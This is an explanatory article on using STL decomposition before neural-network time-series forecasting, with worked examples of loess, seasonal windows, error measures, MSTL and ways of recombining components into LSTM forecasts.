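# STL decomposition before neural forecasting: when it improves accuracy and how it misleads

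## What does it mean to decompose a series before a neural network forecasts it?

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, usually at equal intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales or a city's hourly electricity use. Some forecasters predict its future values in two stages. They first split the past values into a slow movement, a repeating seasonal pattern and a remainder, for example with STL (Seasonal-Trend decomposition using Loess), a statistical method from 1990. Then they train a neural network on these parts instead of the original numbers. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, and training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs come close to the right answers in a set of examples.

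If sales jump every December, a short calculation can estimate the jump and remove it from the series, so the network has only the less regular movements to model. But the network might have learned the jump anyway, and the extra stage can introduce errors of its own. A badly estimated December pattern goes straight into the final forecast, whatever the network does.

Suppose, for example, that a toy shop has sixty monthly sales figures covering five years, in thousands of units. Its underlying level of sales rises steadily from 100 in the first December to 200 in the fifth. Each December the shop sells one and a half times that level, so it sells 150 in the first year and 300 in the fifth.

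### Trend, season and remainder

The trend is the slow movement of the level, here the climb from 100 to 200. The seasonal component is the pattern that recurs with a fixed period, here twelve months. The remainder is what is left after a forecaster takes both of them out. OTexts' *Time series components*, a page of an online forecasting textbook, gives two ways to put the parts together. The additive form sums them:

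$$y_t = T_t + S_t + R_t$$

where $y_t$ is the observation in month $t$, $T_t$ the trend, $S_t$ the seasonal component and $R_t$ the remainder. The multiplicative form takes their product:

$$y_t = T_t \times S_t \times R_t$$

The additive form suits a series whose seasonal swings stay the same size as the level changes. The toy shop's swings grow, with December adding 50 to the trend in the first year and 100 in the fifth. December is always 1.5 times the trend, so the multiplicative form fits. If the fifth December had brought 309 instead of 300, the decomposition would be 309 = 200 × 1.5 × 1.03, where the remainder of 1.03 is 3 percent above its normal value of 1.

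Taking logarithms turns the multiplicative form into the additive one, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. On the log scale, December adds the same 0.405 (the natural logarithm of 1.5) every year. STL produces only additive components, so forecasters usually take logarithms first when the seasonal swings grow with the level of the series.

Deseasonalising a series means subtracting its seasonal component, or dividing by it in the multiplicative case. Reseasonalising a forecast means extending that component over the forecast period and adding it back, or multiplying by it. A deseasonalised series is not smooth because it still contains the remainder, and according to the textbook, its small upturns and downturns can be misleading.

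None of these parts can be observed directly. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that neither trend nor seasonality has a precise formal definition, and that in practice each is usually some smoothed version of the series. Two methods, or one method with two settings, can therefore divide the same 309 differently. Seasonal patterns also drift. In the textbook's example, euro-area orders for electrical equipment, neighbouring years have similar seasonal shapes but distant years may not. If the toy shop's customers gradually moved their Christmas shopping into November, a fixed December factor of 1.5 would become less accurate each year.

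### From a window of past sales to a forecast

The forecast origin is the last moment whose data the forecaster may use, and the horizon is the number of steps to forecast beyond it. If a manager predicts November and December at the end of October, the origin is in October and the horizon is two months. The input window is the stretch of recent observations the network receives when it makes a forecast.

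Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, used a rule of thumb that sets the input window to 1.25 times either the seasonal period or the horizon. For monthly data and a one-year horizon, both versions give fifteen months, which covers a full seasonal cycle. Sliding the window along the series one month at a time produces the training examples, each pairing fifteen known months with the twelve that followed. The toy shop's sixty months yield only 34 such pairs, and neighbouring pairs share almost all their numbers.

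This shortage is one reason forecasters distinguish between local and global models. A local model learns its weights from one series, while a global model learns a single set of weights from many, such as the sales of every product in the shop. When it forecasts doll sales, a global model still takes only recent doll sales as input. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara trained global networks on collections ranging from 72 monthly series to 48,000, and they cautioned that the approach works well only where the series resemble one another.

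Many of the two-stage pipelines in the literature use an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which belongs to the family of recurrent networks: it reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. In the simplest arrangement it reads the window one month at a time. At each step it combines the new value with its own previous output and computes three "gates", lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that work as multipliers. The forget gate $f_t$ scales down the old memory $C_{t-1}$. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content $\tilde{C}_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes into the step's output $h_t$:

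$$C_t = f_t \odot C_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(C_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. After the last month of the window, a final layer of weights converts $h_t$ into the forecast, with one number for each step of the horizon. Training compares the forecast with the true values and adjusts every weight, including those in the gates, to reduce the error. With suitable weights, the network can retain last December's sales through eleven quieter months, but training on a few dozen examples is not guaranteed to find such weights.

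Growth also causes problems. The functions inside an LSTM flatten out for large inputs, so forecasters rescale each window first. The evaluation guide by Hewamalage and colleagues also shows that, on a steadily rising series, machine-learning models have little capacity to predict values above the range of their training data. If a network trains on the toy shop's first four years, the highest monthly value in its training data is 262.5 (the fourth December), but it must forecast 300 for the fifth. Subtracting the trend from each window removes the problem, which is why pipelines often handle trend and season together.

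### Keeping the future out of the test

A network can fit its training examples closely and still forecast badly, so forecasters divide the data into three blocks. They use the training block to set the weights, the validation block to choose settings such as the network's size, and the test block, untouched until the end, to measure the final forecast error. In most of machine learning the division can be random, but a time series should be split in date order. For the toy shop, that means three years of training, the fourth year for validation and the fifth for testing. The 36 months of training data yield only ten training pairs, so a local LSTM is unlikely to do well on monthly data like this.

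A random split would put months from the fifth year among the training examples and ask for a forecast of the third. The model would then be filling gaps between known values, which is usually easier than forecasting. Hewamalage and colleagues allow an exception for purely autoregressive models, which predict from a fixed number of past values, on series whose behaviour does not change over time, but this exception does not generally extend to recurrent networks. Even with a chronological split, decomposing all sixty months before splitting carries information from the test year into the training data.

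A single split tests the forecaster on only one period, which may be unusual. Rolling-origin evaluation averages the error over many starting points by moving the forecast origin forward one step at a time and forecasting again from each. A fixed origin takes less computation, so Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara used one to test 36 network variants on six datasets. For validation, they held back a block at the end of each series, equal in length to the forecast horizon. They then retrained the chosen network with that block included before the final test.

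### Two measures of error

Studies of decomposition mostly report two measures. In both formulas $H$ is the horizon, $Y_k$ the true value at its step $k$, $F_k$ the forecast and $a_k = |Y_k - F_k|$ the size of the error. The first is sMAPE, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by $m_k$, the average of $|Y_k|$ and $|F_k|$:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\left(\frac{a_1}{m_1} + \dots + \frac{a_H}{m_H}\right)$$

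MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, instead divides the forecast's average error by $q$, the average error of a naive forecast on the data up to the origin, the observations $y_1, \dots, y_T$:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{(a_1 + \dots + a_H)/H}{q}, \qquad q = \frac{|y_{M+1} - y_1| + \dots + |y_T - y_{T-M}|}{T-M}$$

For seasonal data $M$ is the seasonal period, so with monthly sales the naive forecast simply repeats the figure from twelve months earlier.

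Suppose the manager forecasts 200 for November and 330 for December, and the shop then sells 220 and 300. The errors are 20 and 30. Each is 9.5 percent of the average of its forecast and outcome (210 and 315), so sMAPE is 9.5. MASE divides the manager's average error, 25, by the average error of a naive forecast that copies last year's figures. The shop's sales exceed those of the same month a year before by 25 on average, so MASE is 1.0. The manager's error is therefore under 10 percent but as large as the naive forecast's average error. That average covers every month of the year, though. Copying the fourth December's 262.5 would have missed the fifth by 37.5, so a MASE of 1 does not mean that the manager only tied with the naive forecast in these two months.

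sMAPE penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. For a true value of 300, a forecast of 270 has an error of 10.5 percent and a forecast of 330 has an error of 9.5 percent. sMAPE also becomes unstable when values approach zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed MASE for this reason in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, after trying the usual measures on three ordinary series, two of them with exact zeros, and finding that only MASE was usable on all three. MASE depends on the naive forecast used in its denominator. Some studies divide by the error of a one-step naive forecast even when the network forecasts many steps ahead, which is harder, so their values can be far above 1. MASE figures from studies with different horizons or different naive forecasts are not comparable.

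### What "helps" has to mean

In a two-stage pipeline for the toy shop, the forecaster takes logarithms of the sales, runs STL and subtracts the seasonal component. The network trains on windows of the deseasonalised numbers and forecasts the next values. The forecaster then extends the seasonal component into the forecast period, adds it to the network's output and undoes the logarithm. If the network forecasts 5.2983 (the logarithm of 200) for the fifth December, adding December's seasonal value of 0.4055 gives 5.7038, the logarithm of 300.

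Researchers have long disagreed about whether a neural network needs the series decomposed first. Some held that networks can learn seasonal patterns from raw data, while others, including Zhang and Qi (2005), concluded that they cannot do so effectively.

Decomposition helps if the pipeline has a lower error on unseen data than the same network trained on the raw series and tuned with equal care. The pipeline should also beat simpler ways of handling the season, since a forecaster who can get the same accuracy from one extra input has no reason to run a decomposition. And it should beat the seasonal naive forecast, because without that comparison nobody can tell whether the network is worth using. Published comparisons often fall short of these standards. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that compare new networks with non-seasonal methods on seasonal data, and others that score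 every method by absolute error but train only their own to minimise it.

There are simpler ways to give the network seasonal information. The forecaster can include the value from twelve months back as an input, or add an on/off input for each month. Petneházi (2019), in a paper also titled *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, explains that on/off inputs treat December and January as no more alike than December and June. Numbering the months from 1 to 12 is worse in one respect, because it puts December and January at opposite ends of the scale. A sine and a cosine of the month's position in the year avoid both problems with two inputs. A seasonal index, the average of each calendar month in the training data, needs only one.

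Kourentzes and Crone (2010) ran a controlled comparison in *Modelling Deterministic Seasonality with Artificial Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*. They simulated eight monthly series, half of them with a retail pattern that peaks at Christmas, much like the toy shop's but without growth. They trained seven versions of a small non-recurrent network, each with six hidden units and the same training procedure, that differed only in how they handled seasonality. They tested each version on the final third of each series with a rolling origin. Because identical networks can end with different errors, they trained each version fifty times from different random starting weights. A gain from decomposition that is smaller than the spread between such runs may be due to chance.

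## How does STL separate trend, season and remainder?

Cleveland, Cleveland, McRae and Terpenning introduced STL in 1990. The method uses loess smoothing to estimate the seasonal component and the trend in turn, each from the data minus the latest estimate of the other. The remainder is what is left after subtracting both from the data.

### Loess

Loess is short for local regression, and it draws a smooth curve through scattered points. Cleveland and Devlin (1988), in *Locally Weighted Regression*, define it one position at a time. To find the height of the curve at time $x$, take the $q$ observations nearest to $x$, give the closer ones more weight, fit a straight line to them and read off the line's height at $x$. Then move to the next time and start again. The weight of observation $i$ is

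$$w_i(x) = W\!\left(\frac{|x_i - x|}{d(x)}\right), \qquad W(u) = \begin{cases}(1-u^3)^3 & 0 \le u < 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the $q$-th nearest observation. $W$ is the tricube function. The line $a + bx$ is the one that minimises the weighted sum of squared errors, $\sum_i w_i(x)\,(y_i - a - b x_i)^2$. A simpler version, of degree 0, fits a constant instead of a line, which amounts to a weighted average.

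With $q = 7$ on equally spaced data, the seven points nearest to a point in the middle of the series lie 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 steps away, so $d(x)$ is 3. The tricube weights are 1 at the centre, 0.89 one step away, 0.35 two steps away and 0 three steps away, so only five of the seven points count. Scaled to sum to 1, their weights are 0.10, 0.26, 0.29, 0.26 and 0.10. A larger $q$ spreads the weight over more points and gives a smoother curve.

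### The inner loop

STL applies loess along the series to get the trend, and across the years to get the season. To get the season, it regroups the data into cycle-subseries, one for each position in the cycle. In a monthly series, all the Januaries form one cycle-subseries and all the Februaries form the next. *STL Decomposition of Time Series Can Benefit Forecasting Done by Statistical Methods* (Ouyang, Ravier and Jabloun, 2021) lists six steps in each pass of the loop. Here $y$ is the series, $p$ is the number of observations in a cycle and $T$ is the current trend, which is zero at the start of the first pass.

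1. Detrend: compute $y - T$.
2. Smooth each cycle-subseries of the result with loess, and extend it by one cycle at each end. Put back in date order, the smoothed values form a series $C$ that is two cycles longer than the data.
3. Pass $C$ through a low-pass filter, which keeps only slow movements: moving averages of length $p$, $p$ and 3, then a loess smoothing. Call the result $L$.
4. Subtract it: the new seasonal component is $S = C - L$.
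5. Deseasonalise: compute $y - S$.
6. Smooth the deseasonalised series with loess. The result is the new trend $T$.

Step 3 isolates the part of the series' general level that remains in the smoothed Januaries, Februaries and so on. That level belongs to the trend. Averaging over one full cycle cancels the seasonal ups and downs, so $L$ contains only the level, which step 4 subtracts to get the seasonal component. The moving averages also shorten the series by exactly the two cycles that step 2 added.

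### One pass by hand

Suppose a shop reports its sales each quarter for three years. The true trend rises by 1 a quarter, from 20 to 31, and the true seasonal component is −3, −1, 0 and +4 over the four quarters of each year. There is no noise, so a perfect decomposition would return these numbers. Keeping the seasonal component the same every year simplifies the arithmetic, because the smoothing in step 2 becomes a plain average.

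The trend starts at zero, so step 1 leaves the sales unchanged. First-quarter sales are 17, 21 and 25, which average 21. The other quarters average 24, 26 and 31. Repeating these four averages every year gives $C$. Any four consecutive values of $C$ average 25.5, so the low-pass filter returns 25.5 everywhere, and step 4 gives a season of −4.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 5.5. Step 5 subtracts the season from the sales, and step 6 smooths the result with a loess window of seven quarters.

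| Quarter | Sales | Season | Deseasonalised | Estimated trend | True trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, Q1 | 17 | −4.5 | 21.5 | 20.95 | 20 |
| Year 1, Q2 | 20 | −1.5 | 21.5 | 21.51 | 21 |
| Year 1, Q3 | 22 | 0.5 | 21.5 | 22.17 | 22 |
| Year 1, Q4 | 27 | 5.5 | 21.5 | 22.93 | 23 |
| Year 2, Q1 | 21 | −4.5 | 25.5 | 24.07 | 24 |
| Year 2, Q2 | 24 | −1.5 | 25.5 | 25.10 | 25 |
| Year 2, Q3 | 26 | 0.5 | 25.5 | 25.90 | 26 |
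| Year 2, Q4 | 31 | 5.5 | 25.5 | 26.93 | 27 |
| Year 3, Q1 | 25 | −4.5 | 29.5 | 28.07 | 28 |
| Year 3, Q2 | 28 | −1.5 | 29.5 | 28.83 | 29 |
| Year 3, Q3 | 30 | 0.5 | 29.5 | 29.49 | 30 |
| Year 3, Q4 | 35 | 5.5 | 29.5 | 30.05 | 31 |

For the second quarter of year 2, for instance, the smoother gives a weight of 0.10 to the value two quarters earlier, 21.5, and a total weight of 0.90 to values of 25.5, so the smoothed value is 25.10.

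The seasonal estimate is wrong after this pass because the fourth quarter comes three quarters after the first, so some of its apparent peak is growth. As a result, the deseasonalised series rises in steps instead of steadily. But the smoothed trend is already close to the true trend in the middle of the series, and the second pass subtracts it before averaging again, which gives a season of −3.37, −1.14, 0.14 and 4.37. A third pass would bring the last figure to 4.09, against a true value of 4. R Project's *Seasonal Decomposition of Time Series by Loess*, the manual page for R's `stl` function, sets two passes as the default and notes that very few usually suffice.

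### Outliers and the outer loop

A strike or a data-entry error can bend both components. STL's optional outer loop limits the damage by weighting each observation according to its remainder $R_t$ from the previous round:

$$\rho_t = \left(1 - \left(\frac{|R_t|}{h}\right)^2\right)^2 \text{ if } |R_t| < h, \text{ otherwise } 0, \qquad h = 6 \times \text{median}\,|R_t|$$

The inner loop then runs again, with each loess weight multiplied by $\rho_t$. If the median absolute remainder is 2, the cut-off $h$ is 12. An observation with a remainder of 6 then has $\rho_t = 0.56$, and one with a remainder of 12 or more has no influence. With the robust option on, R runs fifteen outer rounds of one inner pass each.

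The effect of the robust weights depends on the series. The statsmodels guide to STL in Python, *Seasonal-Trend decomposition using LOESS (STL)*, compares fits with and without them on European production of electrical equipment. The difference is minor, and largest around the financial crisis of 2008. The outer loop keeps an outlier out of the trend and season, but all of it goes into the remainder, so it is still in the deseasonalised series that a network trains on.

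### The settings that matter for a forecast

STL does not estimate the period $p$, so the forecaster has to supply it. It is 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern and 24 for hourly data with a daily one. If the period is wrong, the cycle-subseries mix values from different months or different hours of the day.

The trend window is the number of consecutive observations in the loess fit of step 6. If it is too short, the trend starts to follow the seasonal swings, and if it is too long, real turns in the level fall into the remainder. R's default is the next odd number at or above

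$$\frac{1.5\,p}{1 - 1.5/n_s}$$

where $n_s$ is the seasonal window. For monthly data with $n_s = 7$ the formula gives 22.9, hence a window of 23 months.

The seasonal window $n_s$ is the span of the loess fit in step 2. The textbook section *6.6 STL decomposition* explains that it counts years, whereas the trend window counts observations. A seasonal window of 7 on monthly data therefore estimates each December from Decembers up to three years either side. R has no default for it, and its documentation quotes the 1990 paper's advice that it should be odd and at least 7. The Python version defaults to 7, but its guide recommends changing this in most applications.

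A short seasonal window lets the seasonal component follow noise. With a window of 7, the tricube weights give a December in mid-series a weight of 0.29 in its own seasonal value. If a one-off promotion lifts that December by 100 units, the smoothing in step 2 assigns about 29 of them to the season. With a window of 13 the figure is 14, and with 41 it is 4. The most recent year matters most, because forecasters commonly extend the season by repeating its last cycle, so any part of a promotion assigned to that year's season would recur in every December of the forecast. The last December has no later Decembers to be averaged with, and how much noise gets through depends on the type of fit. R fits a constant by default, and a window of 7 gives the last December a weight of 0.25 in its own value (with seven or more years of data), slightly less than in mid-series. The Python version fits a line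 by default, and the weight is 0.63. With these defaults, the same window produces a much noisier final year in Python than in R.

statsmodels' *Setting the seasonal value in STL* shows the effect on monthly measurements of carbon dioxide in the air since 1958. With a window of 7, the seasonal value of each calendar month jitters from year to year. With 41 it drifts smoothly. The two trends are almost indistinguishable, so a plot of the trend gives no warning that the season is overfitted.

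Setting the seasonal window to "periodic" gives each calendar month a single value for the whole series, the average of its detrended observations. In R's source code, this is a loess of degree 0 with a window ten times the length of the data, followed by an average over each month. A loess of degree 1 with a very long window would instead let each month's value drift in a straight line.

With few years of data, "periodic" is safer against noise, but it cannot follow a real change, such as Christmas shopping that moves into November. Hafen, Anderson and colleagues (2009), in *Syndromic surveillance*, needed both a fixed and a changing season in one model. To detect disease outbreaks, they decomposed the square roots of daily patient counts from emergency departments in Indiana. The day-of-the-week pattern was strictly periodic, but the yearly pattern was not, because flu had one peak in some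 winters and two in others. Averaging across years would have merged these different winters, so they smoothed the yearly component over 90 neighbouring days. They explained the choice in terms of prediction error, to which too stiff a component adds squared bias and too flexible a component adds variance.

### Short series, growing swings and several seasons

Because STL is additive, growing swings call for a transformation first: logarithms, or a square root as in the Indiana study.

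R's `stl` stops with an error unless the series is longer than two full cycles, but meeting this minimum does not make the result reliable. With two years and one month of monthly data, most of the twelve seasonal values are based on two observations each, so half of any one-off jump in the second December goes into the season, even with the "periodic" setting.

The third limit is that STL handles one period at a time. Hourly electricity demand repeats every 24 hours and also every 168, because weekends differ from weekdays. *MSTL* (Bandara, Hyndman and Bergmeir, 2021) extends the method by running STL repeatedly. It drops any period longer than half the series and sorts the rest from shortest to longest. For the electricity data, it runs STL with period 24 and subtracts the daily component, then runs STL with period 168 on what is left and subtracts the weekly one. In the next round, it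 adds the daily component back, re-estimates it with the weekly one removed, and does the same for the weekly component. The trend comes from the last STL run. The shorter period goes first because 168 is a multiple of 24, so an initial STL run with period 168 would absorb the daily pattern too.

Each period has its own seasonal window. Bandara and colleagues used simulations to choose the defaults, which are 11 for the shortest period and 15 for the next.

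They then compared MSTL with STR, a decomposition based on regression, and with TBATS and Prophet, forecasting models whose fitted components can serve as a decomposition. The first test used simulated daily and hourly series, for which the true components are known. They measured the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared gap between the estimated and the true component.

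MSTL was the most accurate on weekly patterns that changed over time in daily data, with an error of 0.067 at the lowest noise level against 0.129 for TBATS, the next best. But in all twelve simulated settings its remainder was further from the truth than those of STR and TBATS, because its estimate of the yearly season was noisy. The daily series were only three years long, so with the "periodic" setting MSTL estimated each calendar day from three observations. With noise of standard deviation 0.6, an average of three values has an error of about 0.35. MSTL's error was 0.36, compared with 0.14 for STR and 0.09 for Prophet. The simulated seasons were also sums of sines and cosines, which is the form that TBATS and Prophet assume.

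The ranking reversed on real data. Bandara and colleagues took 3,601 hours of electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, and made 100 versions by reshuffling blocks of the remainder.

| Method | Trend RMSE | Daily RMSE | Weekly RMSE | Remainder RMSE | Seconds for all 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTL | 207.6 | 149.2 | 180.5 | 312.7 | 7 |
| STR | 399.4 | 408.0 | 214.8 | 580.9 | 612 |
| Prophet | 243.7 | 371.1 | 403.9 | 605.4 | 936 |
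| TBATS | 742.1 | 348.9 | 383.1 | 614.1 | 2,521 |

Nobody knows the true components of a real series, so the test used MSTL's own decomposition of the original data as the truth, which biases the accuracy columns in MSTL's favour. This doesn't affect the running times, where MSTL was nearly ninety times faster than the next method. Someone who has to decompose thousands of series before training a network may reasonably care more about speed than about the simulated errors.

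### How strong is the season?

Once a decomposition exists, two ratios summarise it. The Python library wraquant gives the formula for the strength of seasonality and credits it to Wang, Smith and Hyndman (2006). The strength of trend has the same form:

$$F_S = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R_t)}{\text{Var}(S_t + R_t)}\right), \qquad F_T = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R_t)}{\text{Var}(T_t + R_t)}\right)$$

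$S_t + R_t$ is the detrended series, so $F_S$ is roughly the share of its variance that comes from the season. In the quarterly example, the true season has a variance of 6.5. If the sales also contained unrelated noise with a variance of 1.5, $F_S$ would be 1 − 1.5/8, or 0.81. A value near 0 means there is hardly any season to remove.

Errors in the decomposition carry over into the ratio. Monthly noise with no season should score 0, but with a seasonal window of 7 it scores about a third, because STL moves part of the noise from $R_t$ into $S_t$. Strengths are comparable between series only if the windows were the same, and a modest $F_S$ from a short window is weak evidence of a season.

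### What each smoothed value depends on

In the quarterly example, the trend for the second quarter of year 2 uses the two quarters before it and the two after it. The two later quarters together carry 36 percent of the weight, but someone forecasting from the second quarter would not have them yet.

A single value affects the seasonal component over a longer stretch of the series. Suppose sales in the last quarter had been 47 instead of 35. In the first pass, the fourth-quarter average rises by 4 and the overall level by 1, so the fourth quarter's seasonal value rises by 3 and the other three fall by 1. The deseasonalised figure for the fourth quarter of year 1 drops from 21.5 to 18.5, even though the changed sales figure comes two years later. A numerical seasonal window limits this effect to a few years in each direction, while "periodic" extends it over the whole series. Bandara and colleagues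 count the use of both past and future data as an advantage of dedicated decomposition methods, and it is one when describing a finished series. In a forecasting test, however, it can carry information from the test period into the training data.

At the end of the series there are no later observations, so the loess fit becomes one-sided. With a window of seven, the last quarter gets a weight of 0.63 in its own trend estimate, compared with 0.29 for a quarter in mid-series. Random noise therefore moves the last trend value about 1.6 times as much as one in the middle. This end effect also occurs without noise. In the table of the first pass, the estimated trend is within 0.1 of the truth in the middle but 0.95 too low in the last quarter, where the smoother follows the flat top step of the staircase and has no later values to raise the line.

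Hafen and colleagues saw the same effect in the emergency-department data. The smooth components varied more near the ends of the series and the remainder varied less, so they blended the local curve there with a local constant. Each new day of data also changed the fitted values of earlier days. To set the alarm threshold of their outbreak detector, they therefore refitted the model day by day instead of fitting the whole history once. They kept only the newest day's value from each fit, since that is the only value a health department would have had that morning.

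## How are the components given to the network and recombined into a forecast?

STL splits a series into trend, seasonal and remainder components, and the forecaster must choose which to feed the network and how to handle any others. Most of the literature uses one of five designs. Four fit the statistical part first, with STL or another method, and one fits it together with the network.

| Design | What the network receives | What completes the forecast |
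|---|---|---|
| Season removed | Trend plus remainder | The last seasonal cycle, added back |
| Seasonal inputs | The original series, with seasonal information beside it | Nothing seasonal |
| One network per component | Trend, season and remainder, each in its own network | The sum of the networks' forecasts |
| Network on a forecaster's errors | The past errors of a statistical model | That model's own forecast |
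| Joint fitting (ES-RNN) | The series divided by a level and a seasonal factor that training keeps adjusting | The same level and factor, multiplied back |

### Removing the season and adding it back

Bandara, Hewamalage and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Accuracy of Global Forecasting Models using Time Series Data Augmentation*, give the full order of operations for a global LSTM. Before training, the forecaster takes five steps:

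1. Divide each series by its own mean, which puts large and small series on one scale.
2. Take logarithms. If the collection contains zeros, add 1 first.
3. Run STL and subtract the seasonal component, which leaves trend plus remainder.
4. Cut the result into pairs of windows: an input window and, directly after it, an output window as long as the horizon.
5. In each pair, find STL's trend value for the last month of the input window and subtract it from every number in both windows.

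The LSTM then learns to turn input windows into output windows. To make a forecast, the forecaster passes the latest input window through the network and undoes the preparation:

1. Add the last seasonal cycle, copied forward over the horizon.
2. Add back the trend value subtracted from that window.
3. Exponentiate, and subtract 1 if step 2 of the preparation added it.
4. Multiply by the mean of the series.

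The toy shop has sales data up to the end of October in its fifth year, and the task is to forecast November and December. The 58 known months average about 135, and October's sales were 188. Dividing 188 by 135 and taking the logarithm gives 0.331. Suppose STL splits this into a trend of 0.372 and a seasonal value of −0.041, with no remainder. The input window covers the fifteen months up to October. Its deseasonalised values rise from 0.211 to 0.372, and subtracting October's trend value from each changes this range to −0.161 to 0.

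Suppose the trained network returns 0.015 for November and 0.030 for December, which means growth of about 1.5 and 3 percent since October. STL's seasonal values for the previous November and December are 0.106 and 0.405.

| Step | November | December |
|---|---|---|
| Network output | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Add last year's seasonal value | 0.121 | 0.435 |
| Add October's trend value | 0.493 | 0.807 |
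| Exponentiate | 1.637 | 2.241 |
| Multiply by 135 | 221 | 303 |

The shop goes on to sell 220 and 300.

Dividing by the mean makes no difference in this example. On the log scale, it subtracts a constant from the whole series. STL puts that constant in the trend, and subtracting October's trend value removes it. The division matters only when the series contains zeros and the forecaster has to add 1 before taking logs. *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bandara, Bergmeir and Smyl, 2017) describes an earlier version of the procedure without the division.

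Subtracting the trend value matters much more, because the network then only has to predict growth, and the shop's first four years contain examples of 3 percent growth in two months. The network's forecasts can therefore go beyond the range of the training data, although they cannot rise much more steeply than the steepest training window. Bandara and colleagues tested this in the 2017 paper on sixteen simulated series with increasingly steep exponential growth, each with 130 points for training and 24 for testing. The forecasts followed even the steepest series accurately.

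Copying the last cycle forward assumes that next December's seasonal value will resemble the last one STL estimated. With the "periodic" setting, which the 2017 paper used, that estimate is an average over all years. The network must learn the growth and any seasonal movement that STL left in the series. Its window is longer than a year, so it can pick up a leftover pattern that recurs. The 2017 procedure therefore ran STL on every series with at least two full cycles, seasonal or not, on the grounds that any spurious seasonality would be small and the network could compensate for it. That seems optimistic for the shortest series, in which each seasonal value is an average of only two observations.

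An error in the seasonal component passes almost unchanged into the forecast. If STL had put 0.1 of a one-off promotion into last December's seasonal value, the December forecast would be 334 instead of 303. An error in October's trend value has a less direct effect because the value is used twice. If it is 0.02 too low, every number in the input window is 0.02 too high, and the forecaster later adds back 0.02 too little. A network that raises its output by the same 0.02 cancels the error, while one that does not respond to the shift forecasts 2 percent too low. The network gets little training in this correction because most training windows end in the middle of the series, where STL has data on both sides and estimates the trend more accurately.

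### Giving the network the season as an input

The forecaster can also leave the season in the series and give the network the seasonal component as an extra input. Bandara, Bergmeir and Hewamalage (2019) built both versions on the same LSTM in *LSTM-MSNet*. With seasonal inputs, the forecaster still scales, logs and decomposes the series, but the windows contain the values from before the decomposition. The forecaster subtracts each input window's mean instead of a trend value, and attaches the seasonal component for the window's last observation. Hourly data with a daily and a weekly pattern have two seasonal components, so each window gets two such numbers. The network's output already includes the season, so the forecaster only has to add back the window mean, exponentiate and multiply by the mean of the series.

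For the toy shop, the network receives fifteen logged sales figures, including last December's peak, and October's seasonal value of −0.041. It must produce the December jump itself. The seasonal value alone does not identify the month, because a yearly pattern passes through −0.041 at least once while rising and once while falling, so the network must also use the shape of the window. A sine and a cosine of the month's position identify the month uniquely. *LSTM-MSNet* includes versions that use these inputs, which need no decomposition and so avoid its errors.

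In principle this design could reproduce the previous one, since an LSTM could learn to subtract the seasonal value. Bandara and colleagues expected this to be hard in practice. The network processes one window at a time, and windows from different parts of the cycle can look very different even when the underlying rule is simple.

When the seasonal component is an input, the network must infer next year's season from what followed similar windows in training, so it needs many examples, preferably from series that share a calendar. In the 2019 experiments, removing the season worked better only for a collection of series from unrelated sources. Errors in the seasonal component affect the forecast only through the network's weights, which training can shrink towards zero if the component is too noisy to help. A pipeline that adds the season back includes those errors in full.

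### One network for each component

A third group of pipelines forecasts every component separately. As Dudek, Pełka and Smyl (2020) summarise the reasoning in *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model*, each component is less complex than the original series, so a simpler model can forecast it. The approach is also used with models other than neural networks. For example, Lee and Ko split electricity demand into sub-series of different frequency and fitted a separate ARIMA model, a classical linear forecasting method, to each.

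With networks, the forecaster scales the series, takes logarithms and runs STL as before. The trend, season and remainder each get their own windows, normalisation and LSTM. The forecaster adds the three forecasts, then reverses the logarithm and the scaling. For the shop's December, the networks might return 0.402 for the trend, 0.405 for the season and 0 for the remainder. These sum to 0.807, which gives 303 again.

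The three networks' tasks differ greatly in difficulty. If STL ran with the "periodic" setting, the seasonal series repeats exactly, and a network can do no better than copying the last cycle. With a numerical window the season drifts, and the network may learn to continue the drift, which improves on copying if the drift is real. The remainder is often close to noise, for which the best forecast is near zero. Bandara and colleagues considered forecasting the trend separately in 2017 but decided against it, because continuing an extracted trend is itself a hard forecasting problem, and they preferred to have one network predict the growth directly.

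Forecasting each component with its own network also makes some decomposition errors harder to correct. Suppose STL puts October's trend value 0.02 too low. The remainder is then 0.02 too high, because the components must add up to the data. The trend network continues from the low value, while the remainder network, trained on a series that hovers around zero, predicts a quick return to zero. The combined forecast therefore loses the 0.02, and December's value falls from 303 to 297. A single network that receives both trend and remainder still has the correct total in its window and can correct the error. Separate training also gives the networks no incentive to make errors that cancel, so their errors can add up.

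### A network trained on a forecaster's errors

The first stage can be a complete forecasting model instead of a decomposition. A common choice is exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a running average in which older observations count for less and less, with optional terms for trend and season. The steps are:

1. Fit the statistical model to the training data.
2. Record its errors, the gaps between each observation and the model's forecast for it.
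3. Train the network on windows of these errors.
4. Add the network's predicted error to the statistical model's forecast.

If exponential smoothing forecasts 290 for the toy shop's December and the network predicts that this will be 8 too low, the combined forecast is 298.

The statistical model projects the seasonal component, which exponential smoothing does by repeating its latest seasonal estimates. The network only has to learn regularities that the model missed, and a good model may leave few. Any mistake in the statistical forecast carries over in full to the final forecast unless similar mistakes recur in a pattern the network can learn. The errors used to train the network are usually one-step errors on data the model has already fitted, and they are a poor guide to the model's errors a year ahead.

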